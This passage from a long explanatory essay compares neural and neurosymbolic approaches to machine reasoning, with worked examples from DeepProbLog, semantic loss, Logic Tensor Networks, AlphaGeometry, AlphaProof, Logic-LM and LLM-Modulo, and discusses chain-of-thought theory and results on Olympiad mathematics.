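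Here *p*(chain) is the probability the model gave to that chain, ∇ log *p* is the direction to move the weights to make the chain more likely, and *b* is the average reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, *b* is 0.25, so each success pushes the weights towards producing that chain with a strength of 0.75, and each failure pushes them away from it with a strength of 0.25. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, become more common without anyone writing a rule for them.

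In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it example chains of reasoning. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

The program that compares answers during this training is symbolic and follows exact rules, so a supporter of hybrids can say that the network learned its System 2 from a symbolic program. But the program is not used after training, when every step of the reasoning happens in the network. This is evidence that symbolic programs are useful for training a network to reason, but not that the finished system needs one.

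### What a chain of thought can compute

Mathematicians have known since 2021 that a transformer with a chain of thought can in principle carry out any algorithm. The early proofs showed that it can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a long tape and a head that moves along it one cell at a time. This is slow because the head has to travel along the tape to fetch each stored number. A program that takes *t* steps on an ordinary computer can need on the order of *t*² steps on a Turing machine, and the chain of thought needs a token for each step.

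In June 2026, Li, Svete and colleagues, in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, proved a much better bound. They imitate a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step, as the algorithms in textbooks assume. Each cell holds a word of *w* bits, just long enough to write down any address the program needs, so *w* grows only with the logarithm of the input length plus *t*. The chain of thought works as a log of the program:

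1. The network uses attention to find the values that the next instruction needs. If the log has several entries for one address, it takes the latest.
2. It works out the instruction bit by bit in scratch tokens.
3. It writes down each changed address with its new value, and goes on to the next instruction.

The whole chain takes on the order of *t* × *w*² tokens, or *t* × *w* if the program doesn't multiply, divide or take remainders. The second figure is the best possible, because just writing down a *w*-bit word takes about *w* tokens.

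Sorting a million numbers takes roughly 20 million steps, and *w* is then about 25. Ignoring constant factors, the Turing machine method could need 400 trillion tokens, and the new method about 500 million. A Python interpreter can sort the same list in about a second after a call of a few tokens. The theorem removes one reason for thinking that a network needs a symbolic part in principle, but using one would still be far more efficient for tasks like sorting.

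The theorem also doesn't quite describe today's chatbots. If the chain consists of ordinary tokens, the network must get wider as problems get longer. A fixed-size network must either pass itself lists of numbers instead of tokens or have an additional recurrent layer, which carries a running state from one token to the next. And the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The transformer that learned to run MicroPy programs is evidence that training can find such weights, at least for short programs.

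### Gold medals without tools

The strongest evidence that a network can reason at length without a symbolic program comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's.

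The two companies described their conditions differently. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, said the model worked under the students' time limits with "no tools or internet", which excludes calculators, code, web search and proof checkers. Google said its model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, worked "end-to-end in natural language". That excludes translating the problems into Lean, as Google DeepMind's systems had required a year earlier, but doesn't explicitly exclude calculators or code. Google also gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

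These results are hard to reconcile with the view that long chains of deduction require a logic program. One bad step can make a proof fail, yet the models wrote five complete proofs. However, Olympiad problems are meant for people with pencil and paper, so they need little calculation. The problem that both models missed asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 × 2,025 grid to leave exactly one bare square in each row and column. The answer, 2,112, depends on finding a clever arrangement, and a calculator wouldn't have helped much. The Olympiad is therefore good evidence about deduction and a sense of which step to try next, but not about long exact computation.

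The medals also don't show that the models can be trusted without a checker, because human experts had to read the proofs to establish which were correct. If a model writes five correct proofs and one wrong answer, its user still has to tell them apart. A symbolic verifier can do that reliably if someone states the problem formally.

### Rules inside trained networks

To learn whether the network follows rules inside, researchers have to examine its internal values, because a score can't show this. Addition is the best-studied case. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. The rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". On the exact path, the final digits 6 and 9 activate an entry in a learned table for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

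The exact path works much like a rule, since it gives the last digit whatever the other digits are. The network also uses it outside arithmetic. The same table entry, for 6 and 9, became active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year 1995. Adding 1959 to a *Polymer* volume number gives its year. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

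*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in another network, Llama 3.1 8B, from a test on all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. This is consistent with the circles Goodfire found in that model, because a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10.

Training can therefore produce a network that combines a small exact rule with a rough estimate, without a symbolic module. But this method doesn't extend easily to long numbers. Possible answers with the right last digit are 10 apart, so the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, which is easy for 36 + 59 but very hard for a sum in the millions. Anthropic also warns that its technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the technique itself.

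Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something closer to algebra in Llama 3 70B. They studied how the model works out an abstract rule from examples. Suppose the prompt contains the made-up groups "dax wug dax" and "fep mib fep", followed by "zor tul". The rule is ABA, so the next word should be "zor". Three sets of attention heads do this in turn:

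1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" turn each word into a variable according to its relation to the others, so "dax wug dax" becomes A B A.
2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" continue the pattern of variables and predict that A comes next.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up what A stands for in the current group and produce "zor".

This matters to the dispute because critics of neural networks have long held that human-like abstraction requires variables, and Llama seems to have developed them through ordinary training. In November 2026, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* reported that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind also develop symbol abstraction heads, so they don't require a huge model or text from the internet.

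Marcus was right that variables are useful for abstraction, and Hinton was right that a network can learn what it needs. Hinton's remark that nothing between a network's input and output resembles strings of symbols now looks too strong, although the variables in Llama are lists of numbers. The evidence is strongest against the idea that engineers must build the variables in. It shows little about reliability over long tasks, because the rule in this example has only two variables and the model applies it to only three words.

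### Long calculations

Critics reply that long exact computations still go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *q* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *q*ⁿ. At 99.99% per step, it would complete a thousand steps correctly about 90% of the time, ten thousand 37% of the time, and a hundred thousand almost never. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, models simulating their own programs often failed this way, and zero-error horizons show a similar limit when models answer without a chain of thought. Sah's compiled circuits avoid most such errors, but ordinary training produced nothing as accurate.

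A model is more likely to succeed if it checks its work. If it caught nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of completing ten thousand steps would rise from 37% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning rewards this kind of checking, so the calculation above is too pessimistic for reasoning models. But a calculator makes practically no errors, and no network has matched that on long computations by checking its work.

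Critics also point out that the leading companies give their models tools, and ask why OpenAI would let o3 run Python if one network were enough. Efficiency is a large part of the reason, since long reasoning in text took about eight times as many tokens as code in Bai and colleagues' comparison. People use calculators for the same reason, and that doesn't mean they can't reason. Tool use would count against the single-network view only if tools helped with the reasoning itself. The best evidence that they do is that Lin and Xu's small model did better with Python even on the most abstract Olympiad problems, though extra training may explain part of that gain.

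## Systems that train a neural network and a logic program together

When a program rewards a model for correct answers, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it gives one score to a whole chain of reasoning without showing which step went wrong. Neurosymbolic researchers such as Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Luc De Raedt build systems that correct the network more specifically. In these systems, a logical rule takes the network's outputs as input, and training traces the final error back through the rule to each output. The rule therefore has to be differentiable, so that a small change in an output produces a small change in the result.

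### Adding two handwritten digits

The standard example is *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), a programming language that extends ProbLog, an older language in which facts have probabilities. A ProbLog program might state that a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, that either sets off an alarm, that Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and that she calls if she hears it. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it sounds with probability 0.28, and Mary calls with probability 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14.

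DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of the probabilities. In the example, a network reads images of handwritten digits, and one logical rule defines their sum. The training data gives the sum for each pair of images but not the digits themselves. Suppose that the correct sum is 3 and that the network reads the images like this:

| Digit | Left image | Right image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
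| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The program looks for every way to get 3. Here these are 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, because the network gives 0 and 3 no probability. It multiplies within each case and adds the results:

P(sum = 3) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which here is −log 0.74 ≈ 0.30. The loss would be zero if the network assigned probability 1 to a pair of digits that add up to 3.

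The gradient measures how much each reading affects the result. Raising the probability that the left image is a 1 increases P(sum = 3) at a rate of 0.8, the probability that the right image is a 2. Raising the probability that the left image is a 2 increases it at a rate of only 0.2. Each image's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others. The combination 1 + 2 contributes 0.72 of the total 0.74, or 97%. Training therefore pushes the left image's probability of being a 1 from 0.9 towards 0.97, and the right image's probability of being a 2 from 0.8 towards 0.97. The push is stronger on the right, where the network was less certain. The error then passes back through the network's layers in the usual way.

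The network can learn the digits from sums alone because some sums have only one possible pair of digits. Only 0 + 0 makes 0 and only 9 + 9 makes 18, so these pairs work like labelled images. Once the network recognises a 0, it can learn to recognise a 1 from pairs that add up to 1, and so on.

In larger programs, different proofs can overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. Adding the 0.1 for a burglary to the 0.2 for an earthquake gives 0.3, which double-counts the case where both happen. DeepProbLog avoids this by turning the relevant rules into a logical formula and compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that counts every case once. The circuit also computes the gradients.

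### What a calculator call leaves out

A network that calls a calculator has to settle on one reading of each image before the calculation. It reads both images as 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the calculator then returns 2. The answer is wrong, but the calculator provides no gradient to trace the error to the right-hand image. Training can only reward or penalise the whole attempt, so penalising this failure also makes the correct reading of the left-hand image less likely.

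Averaged over many attempts, though, a reward of 1 for each correct sum pushes the network in the same direction as DeepProbLog does. The average push is the gradient of P(sum = 3), and DeepProbLog uses the same gradient divided by P(sum = 3). DeepProbLog calculates the direction directly, whereas training with a calculator estimates it from random attempts. If the network succeeds 74% of the time, a few dozen attempts give useful information. If it succeeds one time in a million, almost every attempt fails and provides very little information. The argument from differentiability is therefore strong for problems that a network rarely solves by chance, and weaker for problems that it often gets right.

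Differentiable rules also reduce the need for labels. Dietz and Klakow's gated calculator needed questions labelled with the right numbers, whereas DeepProbLog needs only the sums as labels.

In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez (2025) gives another reason for thinking that tool calls aren't enough. He separates hybrid systems, in which a network exchanges results with a symbolic program, from integrated ones, in which symbolic knowledge shapes the network's structure or its loss. He accepts that a language model becomes neurosymbolic when it writes and runs code, but objects that it runs the code "without a formal semantics", that is, without an exact account of what the network's states stand for in logic.

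Garcez's example is a network that learns from pictures which of two towers is taller. Suppose researchers can extract from it the rule that if one tower is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first is taller than the third. The rule holds for any number of towers, and the same pattern holds for the values of handwritten digits. Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't cause errors to build up. Python's rules for comparing numbers are just as exact, but they have no connection to the network's judgements about towers. Garcez's approach would provide that connection, but only as far as the extracted rule matches what the network does, which researchers measure as fidelity.

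Mättas, Järv and Tammet draw the line differently from Garcez. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, they treat most tool calling as "adjacent context", except when the model produces something like a program or a database query that exact rules then execute or check.

### Penalties for breaking a rule

Some methods use the rule only as a penalty during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, point out that putting an ordinary logic solver inside the training process makes it impossible to trace errors back. Their semantic loss measures how far a network's outputs are from satisfying a rule α. Up to a constant factor, it is

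*L*(α, *p*) = −log Σ ∏ *p*ᵢ ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the network's probability that output *i* is true. The sum runs over every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies α. For each combination, the left-hand product covers the true outputs and the right-hand product covers the false ones.

Suppose a network gives a picture 0.8 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse", and the rule is that exactly one label is true. Three combinations satisfy it:

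- only cat: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only dog: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only horse: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

The probabilities of the valid outputs add up to 0.572, so the loss is −log 0.572 ≈ 0.56. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so developers can apply this loss to unlabelled pictures. The loss rewards the network for settling on one answer, and developers add it to the ordinary loss with a weight they choose.

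*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities, and replaces the words of logic with arithmetic on them. "*A* and *B*" becomes *ab*, "*A* or *B*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*, and "if *A* then *B*" becomes 1 − *a* + *ab*. For example, suppose the rule is that friends of smokers smoke, and a network gives 0.9 to "Ann smokes", 0.8 to "Ann and Bob are friends" and 0.3 to "Bob smokes". The "if" part is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the rule's degree of truth is 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50. Training can increase this by raising the network's value for "Bob smokes" or lowering its value for "Ann smokes".

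To score a rule about everyone, the method averages the results for all pairs of people, giving extra weight to the worst violations. A rule can therefore have exceptions and still be mostly true. The loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules.

Xu and colleagues object that arithmetic like this loses the exact meaning of the logic. If *A* is 0.5 true, "*A* and *A*" is only 0.25 true, although the two mean the same thing. The penalty therefore depends on how someone words a rule. When they tried a similar method on the rule that exactly one label is true, one wording was completely true whatever the network's outputs were, so it couldn't train anything. Their semantic loss gives every wording of a rule the same penalty. Badreddine and colleagues address a different problem. Some of their formulas have a gradient of zero in extreme cases. For example, when *a* and *b* are both 0,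 a small change in either leaves *ab* at 0. They correct this by moving the values slightly away from the extremes.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues compared their system with an ordinary network that took both images as input and predicted one of the 19 possible sums. Xu and colleagues compared networks trained with and without semantic loss.

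| Test | Ordinary network | With logic |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepProbLog** | | |
| Sum of two digits, 30,000 examples | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Sum of two digits, 3,000 examples | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| Sum of two digits, 300 examples | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| **Semantic loss** | | |
| Single digits, 100 labelled images | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Single digits, all images labelled | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Route across a grid: valid | 7.0% | 69.9% |
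| Route across a grid: correct | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Ranking of four kinds of sushi: valid | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Ranking of four kinds of sushi: correct | 1.0% | 13.6% |

Logic helps most when there are few examples. The ordinary network has to learn sums for 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. But with 300 examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied a great deal between runs. The same trained network also added two-digit numbers with 93.4% accuracy and no further training. An ordinary network trained on 1,500 examples of such sums got 1.3% right.

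The ordinary network is a weak baseline because Manhaeve and colleagues didn't give it the rule for addition. A fairer baseline would read the digits and call a calculator. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network read 99.3% of single digits correctly after training on labelled images, so it would read both digits in a pair correctly about 98.7% of the time, compared with DeepProbLog's 97.2%. DeepProbLog has the advantage when the digits are unlabelled.

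Semantic loss also looks less impressive against stronger alternatives. With 100 labelled images, a simpler penalty that encouraged the network to be confident, without using a logical rule, reached 96.3%. On the grid, the network received the start, the destination and the missing connections as exact data, so a short conventional program would have found a shortest route every time. Xu and colleagues say they designed these tests to show the effect of semantic loss, not to set records.

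The sushi test is a better case for combining the two, because no program can calculate what people like, so the network has to learn it from data. The network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict their ranking of four others. Rules could exclude impossible rankings, such as one with two kinds in first place. A penalty during training makes violations less common but doesn't prevent them, and 45% of the network's rankings were still impossible.

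### Satisfying the rules with the wrong answer

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning what its symbols mean. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on sets of three images, where the third showed the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to read every image as 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. The researchers had to add a loss term that rewarded varied answers. The network still learned only zeros when this term had a weight of 2, but it learned the digits reliably with a weight of 8.

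In another experiment, each training example showed two coins and was labelled only with whether they had landed the same way up. These labels don't determine which side is heads, because swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves every label unchanged. Of 100 training runs, 56 found no solution, 33 found one that fitted the data but wasn't the intended one, and 11 found the intended one. With ten extra examples that also gave the side of one coin, 92 runs found the intended solution.

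### Too many proofs

A program with *n* independent yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ combinations, or over a million for 20 facts. When adding two handwritten ten-digit numbers, up to ten billion pairs can give the same total. A program can often avoid listing all the possibilities, for example by adding one column at a time and keeping track of the carry. In general, though, calculating the exact probability is a counting problem with no known method that is always fast.

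Finding the proofs and compiling the circuit takes time even in DeepProbLog's small tests. It took about 0.01 seconds per example for sums of two digits and 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game with four visible cards. DeepProbLog saves time by reusing a compiled circuit when another example has the same structure, so all single-digit sums need only 19 circuits.

*DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), which De Raedt co-wrote, is a more recent attempt to solve this problem. It argues that most earlier work sped up the probability calculation but still assumed that finding the proofs took little computation. The system uses a neural network to guide the search. Suppose a program has to prove that Turkey is in Asia, using an uncertain rule that a country is probably on the same continent as its neighbour. It can try Iraq, which leads to a proof, or Greece, which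 doesn't. The network scores each possible next step, and the system converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of the answer is the sum over all successful proofs.

The change makes the system faster but alters the meaning of its results. DeepProbLog calculates how likely a statement is to be true, whereas DeepProofLog calculates how likely its guided search is to prove the statement. Jiao and colleagues report that DeepProofLog was more accurate and efficient than earlier neurosymbolic systems and could handle larger databases of facts.

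When there are few enough possible steps, DeepProofLog can account for all of them exactly. When there are too many, it samples some proofs and learns from rewards by reinforcement learning, much as language models learn to use tools. On the largest problems, it therefore loses part of the advantage that differentiability is said to provide. It still has exact rules for every step of a proof, unlike a language model reasoning in words.

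### Where the rules come from

DeepProbLog needed a person to write the rule for addition. Manhaeve and colleagues relaxed this requirement by leaving gaps in programs for a network to fill. They gave the system a sorting procedure without the step that decides whether to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, it sorted lists of 64 perfectly. Ordinary networks usually generalise much less well, but this network had to learn only the comparison because the rest of the procedure was already written.

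This approach suits subjects where people already know the rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies it to business processes such as loan applications. It is much less suitable for everyday knowledge, because common sense is hard to write down as rules, as people working on the Cyc project found.

Garcez proposes getting the rules from the network itself. In his proposed cycle, researchers train a network a little, extract rules from it, reason about the rules, and build the corrected knowledge back into the network before training it further. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, Garcez (2025) describes how researchers extracted rules from a network that predicted problem gambling and used them to check whether it discriminated indirectly by gender. But he calls extraction the main bottleneck of the approach and says it may be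 impossible for networks as large as language models. Researchers have found some rule-like parts in a large network, such as the attention heads that handle patterns like ABA in Llama 3 70B, but these are far from a set of rules for the whole model.

### Large language models

Little of this work has reached large language models. Garcez acknowledged in December 2025 that the leading AI companies hadn't adopted neurosymbolic AI as a mainstream approach. In August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues, including Garcez and Lamb, still described differentiable links between networks and rules as a goal for industry.

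Semantic loss is hard to apply to language models, partly because it adds up the probabilities of every combination of outputs that satisfies a rule. If a model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. The formula also treats outputs as independent, but each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Most requests to a chatbot have no complete set of rules that a correct answer must satisfy.

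One related method does work with language models as they write. A program tracks which tokens a grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the grammar describes the expressions a calculator accepts, the model can't produce one in the wrong form. Chiatti and colleagues include this among the ways to guarantee that an output meets a requirement. However, the guarantee covers only the form, so the model could still subtract a number it should have added, as in the bakery problem.

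Chiatti and colleagues want to replace the "brittle glue code" between neural networks and symbolic programs with differentiable methods. They admit that companies can release products without these methods, because ordinary software already gives engineers strict control over what a network's output can do. Differentiable methods would have to improve on that control enough to justify rebuilding systems that already work.

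## Systems in which a network proposes and a symbolic program searches or checks

Google DeepMind's best-known systems for mathematics leave the logic program unchanged, unlike DeepProbLog and similar systems, which alter it so that a network can learn through it. In the DeepMind systems, a network suggests a step that might help, and the program works out exactly what follows from the step or whether it is valid. The result determines what the network tries next. A bad suggestion wastes time but shouldn't make the answer wrong, because the program discards it.

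### AlphaGeometry

Many geometry proofs depend on a point that the problem doesn't mention, and finding it is often the hard part. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, left this part to a small language model and everything else to a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. They called the system AlphaGeometry. Suppose that a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal:

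1. The engine applies its rules to the given facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and suggests a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine resumes. It now has BD = DC, and it knows that B, D and C lie on one line. The triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, so their angles match, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.
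4. If the engine had got stuck again, the model would have suggested another point.

The engine also writes equations for angles, lengths and ratios and solves them together. From *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, for example, it deduces that *b* = *d*, because both equal half of *a* + *c*. It usually finishes within seconds. But its rules apply only to points already in the figure, and infinitely many others could be added.

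The engine also generated the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the conclusion. For example, one proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC used two further points, D and E. The training text presents such points as steps of the proof, so the network learns to add them. This method produced 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with extra points, without using any human proofs.

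AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while its symbolic engine alone solved 14. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs, and the engine solved only 15 with points that GPT-4 suggested. According to Belle and Marcus, Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry in Kahneman's terms, with the language model supplying quick ideas and the engine deliberate reasoning.

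The network's ideas turned out to be easier to replace than this implies. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe an engine they wrote that ran about 24 times as fast on these problems. With random extra points instead of a network's suggestions, it solved 25. They then had the program draw each figure numerically and prefer points with a special position, such as one where three lines meet. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, this version solved 28, on ordinary processors and without a neural network.

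On a harder set of 409 problems, their rules solved 64.3%, random points 49.9% and AlphaGeometry 43.3%. The comparison puts AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage, because they had to run it with a much smaller search than Trinh and colleagues had used. Still, a fast exact search can make up for poor guesses, at least in a subject where a program can test a guess in two seconds.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved both the network and the symbolic engine, and gave the network access to the engine's findings. In the first version, the network suggested points without that information until the engine succeeded. In AlphaGeometry 2, the network receives three lists before each suggestion: what the engine has proved, what would follow if the goal were true, and what appears true when the program measures the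 drawing. Facts that appear true in the drawing but that the engine hasn't proved are clues to what the proof is missing.

| System | Olympiad problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | 25 |
| Duan and colleagues' engine with points chosen by rules | 28 |
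| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

On a fuller set of 50 problems, AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, its symbolic engine alone solved 16, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved none. The search also matters. When Chervonyi and colleagues limited the model to its most likely suggestion, it solved 2 of the 26 problems that require adding points to the diagram. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9.

A symbolic program is exact only if its code is correct. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, for a problem from 2020, is wrong. The proof's ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line without having established it. The researchers suspect a programming mistake and count AlphaGeometry's score as 24.

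### AlphaProof

The proof checker Lean has a better defence against such mistakes. A Lean proof is code, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the last. As long as the kernel is sound, errors in other parts of the software cannot let a false proof through.

People usually write Lean proofs as a series of commands called tactics. To prove that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, for instance, a tactic can introduce *p*, the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 other than 1. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so *p* must be larger than *n*. The theorem doesn't mention *n*! + 1, so somebody has to think of it, as with the midpoint D.

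Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained a network to find such steps. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, works like this:

1. The network reads the current state of the proof, meaning the known facts and the remaining goals. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps are left.
2. Lean runs each tactic. The system drops any that fail, and the others lead to new states.
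3. A search program chooses which tactic to follow further, and the process repeats from there.
4. If the search completes a proof, the kernel checks the whole of it, and the network trains on the steps that worked.

The search follows the tactic with the highest value of

γᵀ⁻¹ + *c* *p* √*N* / (*n* + 1)

Here *T* is the estimated number of steps left, γ is a number below 1, *p* is the probability that the network gave the tactic, *N* is the number of choices the search has already made at this state, and *n* is the number of times it chose this tactic. The first term favours tactics that seem close to finishing the proof. The second, weighted by *c*, favours tactics that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried. With *p* = 0.5 and *N* = 100, the second term is 5*c* for an untried tactic and 0.1*c* for one that the search has tried 49 times.

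Lean reports whether each step is valid but provides no gradient, so AlphaProof's network learned by reinforcement learning. Each tactic reduced the reward by one point, which favored short proofs. AlphaProof is therefore evidence that a network can learn a great deal from an exact program without a differentiable connection, if it has enough practice. The main training took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

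AlphaProof also needed problems, and people have written few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or refute.

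At the 2024 Olympiad, experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. Gemini suggested hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. It then trained for two to three days on variations of each problem. It proved three of the five, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, which brought the combined score to 28 points, one short of gold.

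The models that won gold a year later worked in English, so a language model doesn't need Lean to find olympiad proofs.

### Solvers for logic puzzles

Translation plays a larger part in systems that answer logic questions. In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model restates each question in a formal language and passes the result to a solver. Suppose five books stand on a shelf and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. The model represents each book's position as a variable from 1 to 5 and writes the clue as blue > yellow. It translates the other clues in the same way, the solver finds an arrangement that satisfies them all, and a last step turns that arrangement into an answer in words.

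Logic-LM leaves more to the symbolic program than PAL does. A model using PAL writes the solution steps as Python code, whereas Logic-LM's model only describes the problem for a solver. If the solver can't run the description, the model gets the error message and tries again. Across five sets of logic questions, Logic-LM improved on direct answers by an average of 39.2% and on chain of thought by 18.4%.

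The reasoning is reliable only if the translation is accurate. If the model mistakenly writes blue < yellow, the description is still valid, so the solver returns an answer to the wrong problem without any error message.

### Critics for plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that using a language model only as a translator wastes the knowledge it contains, and that a one-way pipeline shouldn't be called neurosymbolic. In the paper's alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a complete plan, and several critics check different aspects of it, such as whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. The problems they find go into the next prompt, and the model revises the plan until every critic accepts it. Experts can also use the model to help write the rules that the critics apply.

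If the critics are sound, any plan they accept is correct. But the system can't find a good plan that the model never proposes.

Kambhampati and colleagues based their case on the models' poor record without critics. On a range of standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. On Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, Claude 3 Opus did best of six models, solving 59.3% of 600 problems. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, it solved none, and no model solved more than one without an example to follow. Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program. They concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans rather than working them out.

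Criticising themselves didn't improve the models either. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. Letting it check its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

All these results come from models from 2024 or earlier, which wrote little or no reasoning before they answered. Later reasoning models plan better on their own, but not reliably. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, also a planning problem. It did much better when it could write a program, and GPT-5.4 did better on Tong and colleagues' algorithmic problems when it could run one. These tasks differ from Blocksworld, so the results aren't directly comparable.

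The paper's general argument has held up less well than its design. The argument is that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning, because some logic questions take far longer than others. But a reasoning model can spend more tokens on a harder question. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that step-by-step prompts or training change the original problem. That is a weak reason to deny that the resulting model reasons, especially after the 2025 Olympiad.

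They also acknowledged that a model might learn to criticise itself if its training included corrections as well as correct answers. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought provides something similar, since it rewards a model for finding and fixing its mistakes.

### General models that call a checker

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof each needed a specially trained network and a search program built around it. Recent systems get similar results by giving an ordinary language model access to a solver or checker. Stefan Szeider sums up the principle in his 2026 tutorial, *Neurosymbolic AI: Solvers and LLMs*, as "let the LLM propose, let the solver check."

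Szeider gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 fewer than 50 lines of instructions and a Python interpreter with a library for constraint problems, which require finding values that satisfy a set of conditions. The model solved all 101 problems in a standard collection, compared with about 70% for the best method that followed a fixed sequence of steps. It made between 1 and 28 calls per problem and revised its work after each result. In one puzzle the numbers were too long for the solver, so the model reformulated the sum column by column, with carries. Using 800 lines of instructions didn't help, but the choice of model mattered. On a sample of ten problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 87% of the time, and models from DeepSeek and xAI between 80% and 83%.

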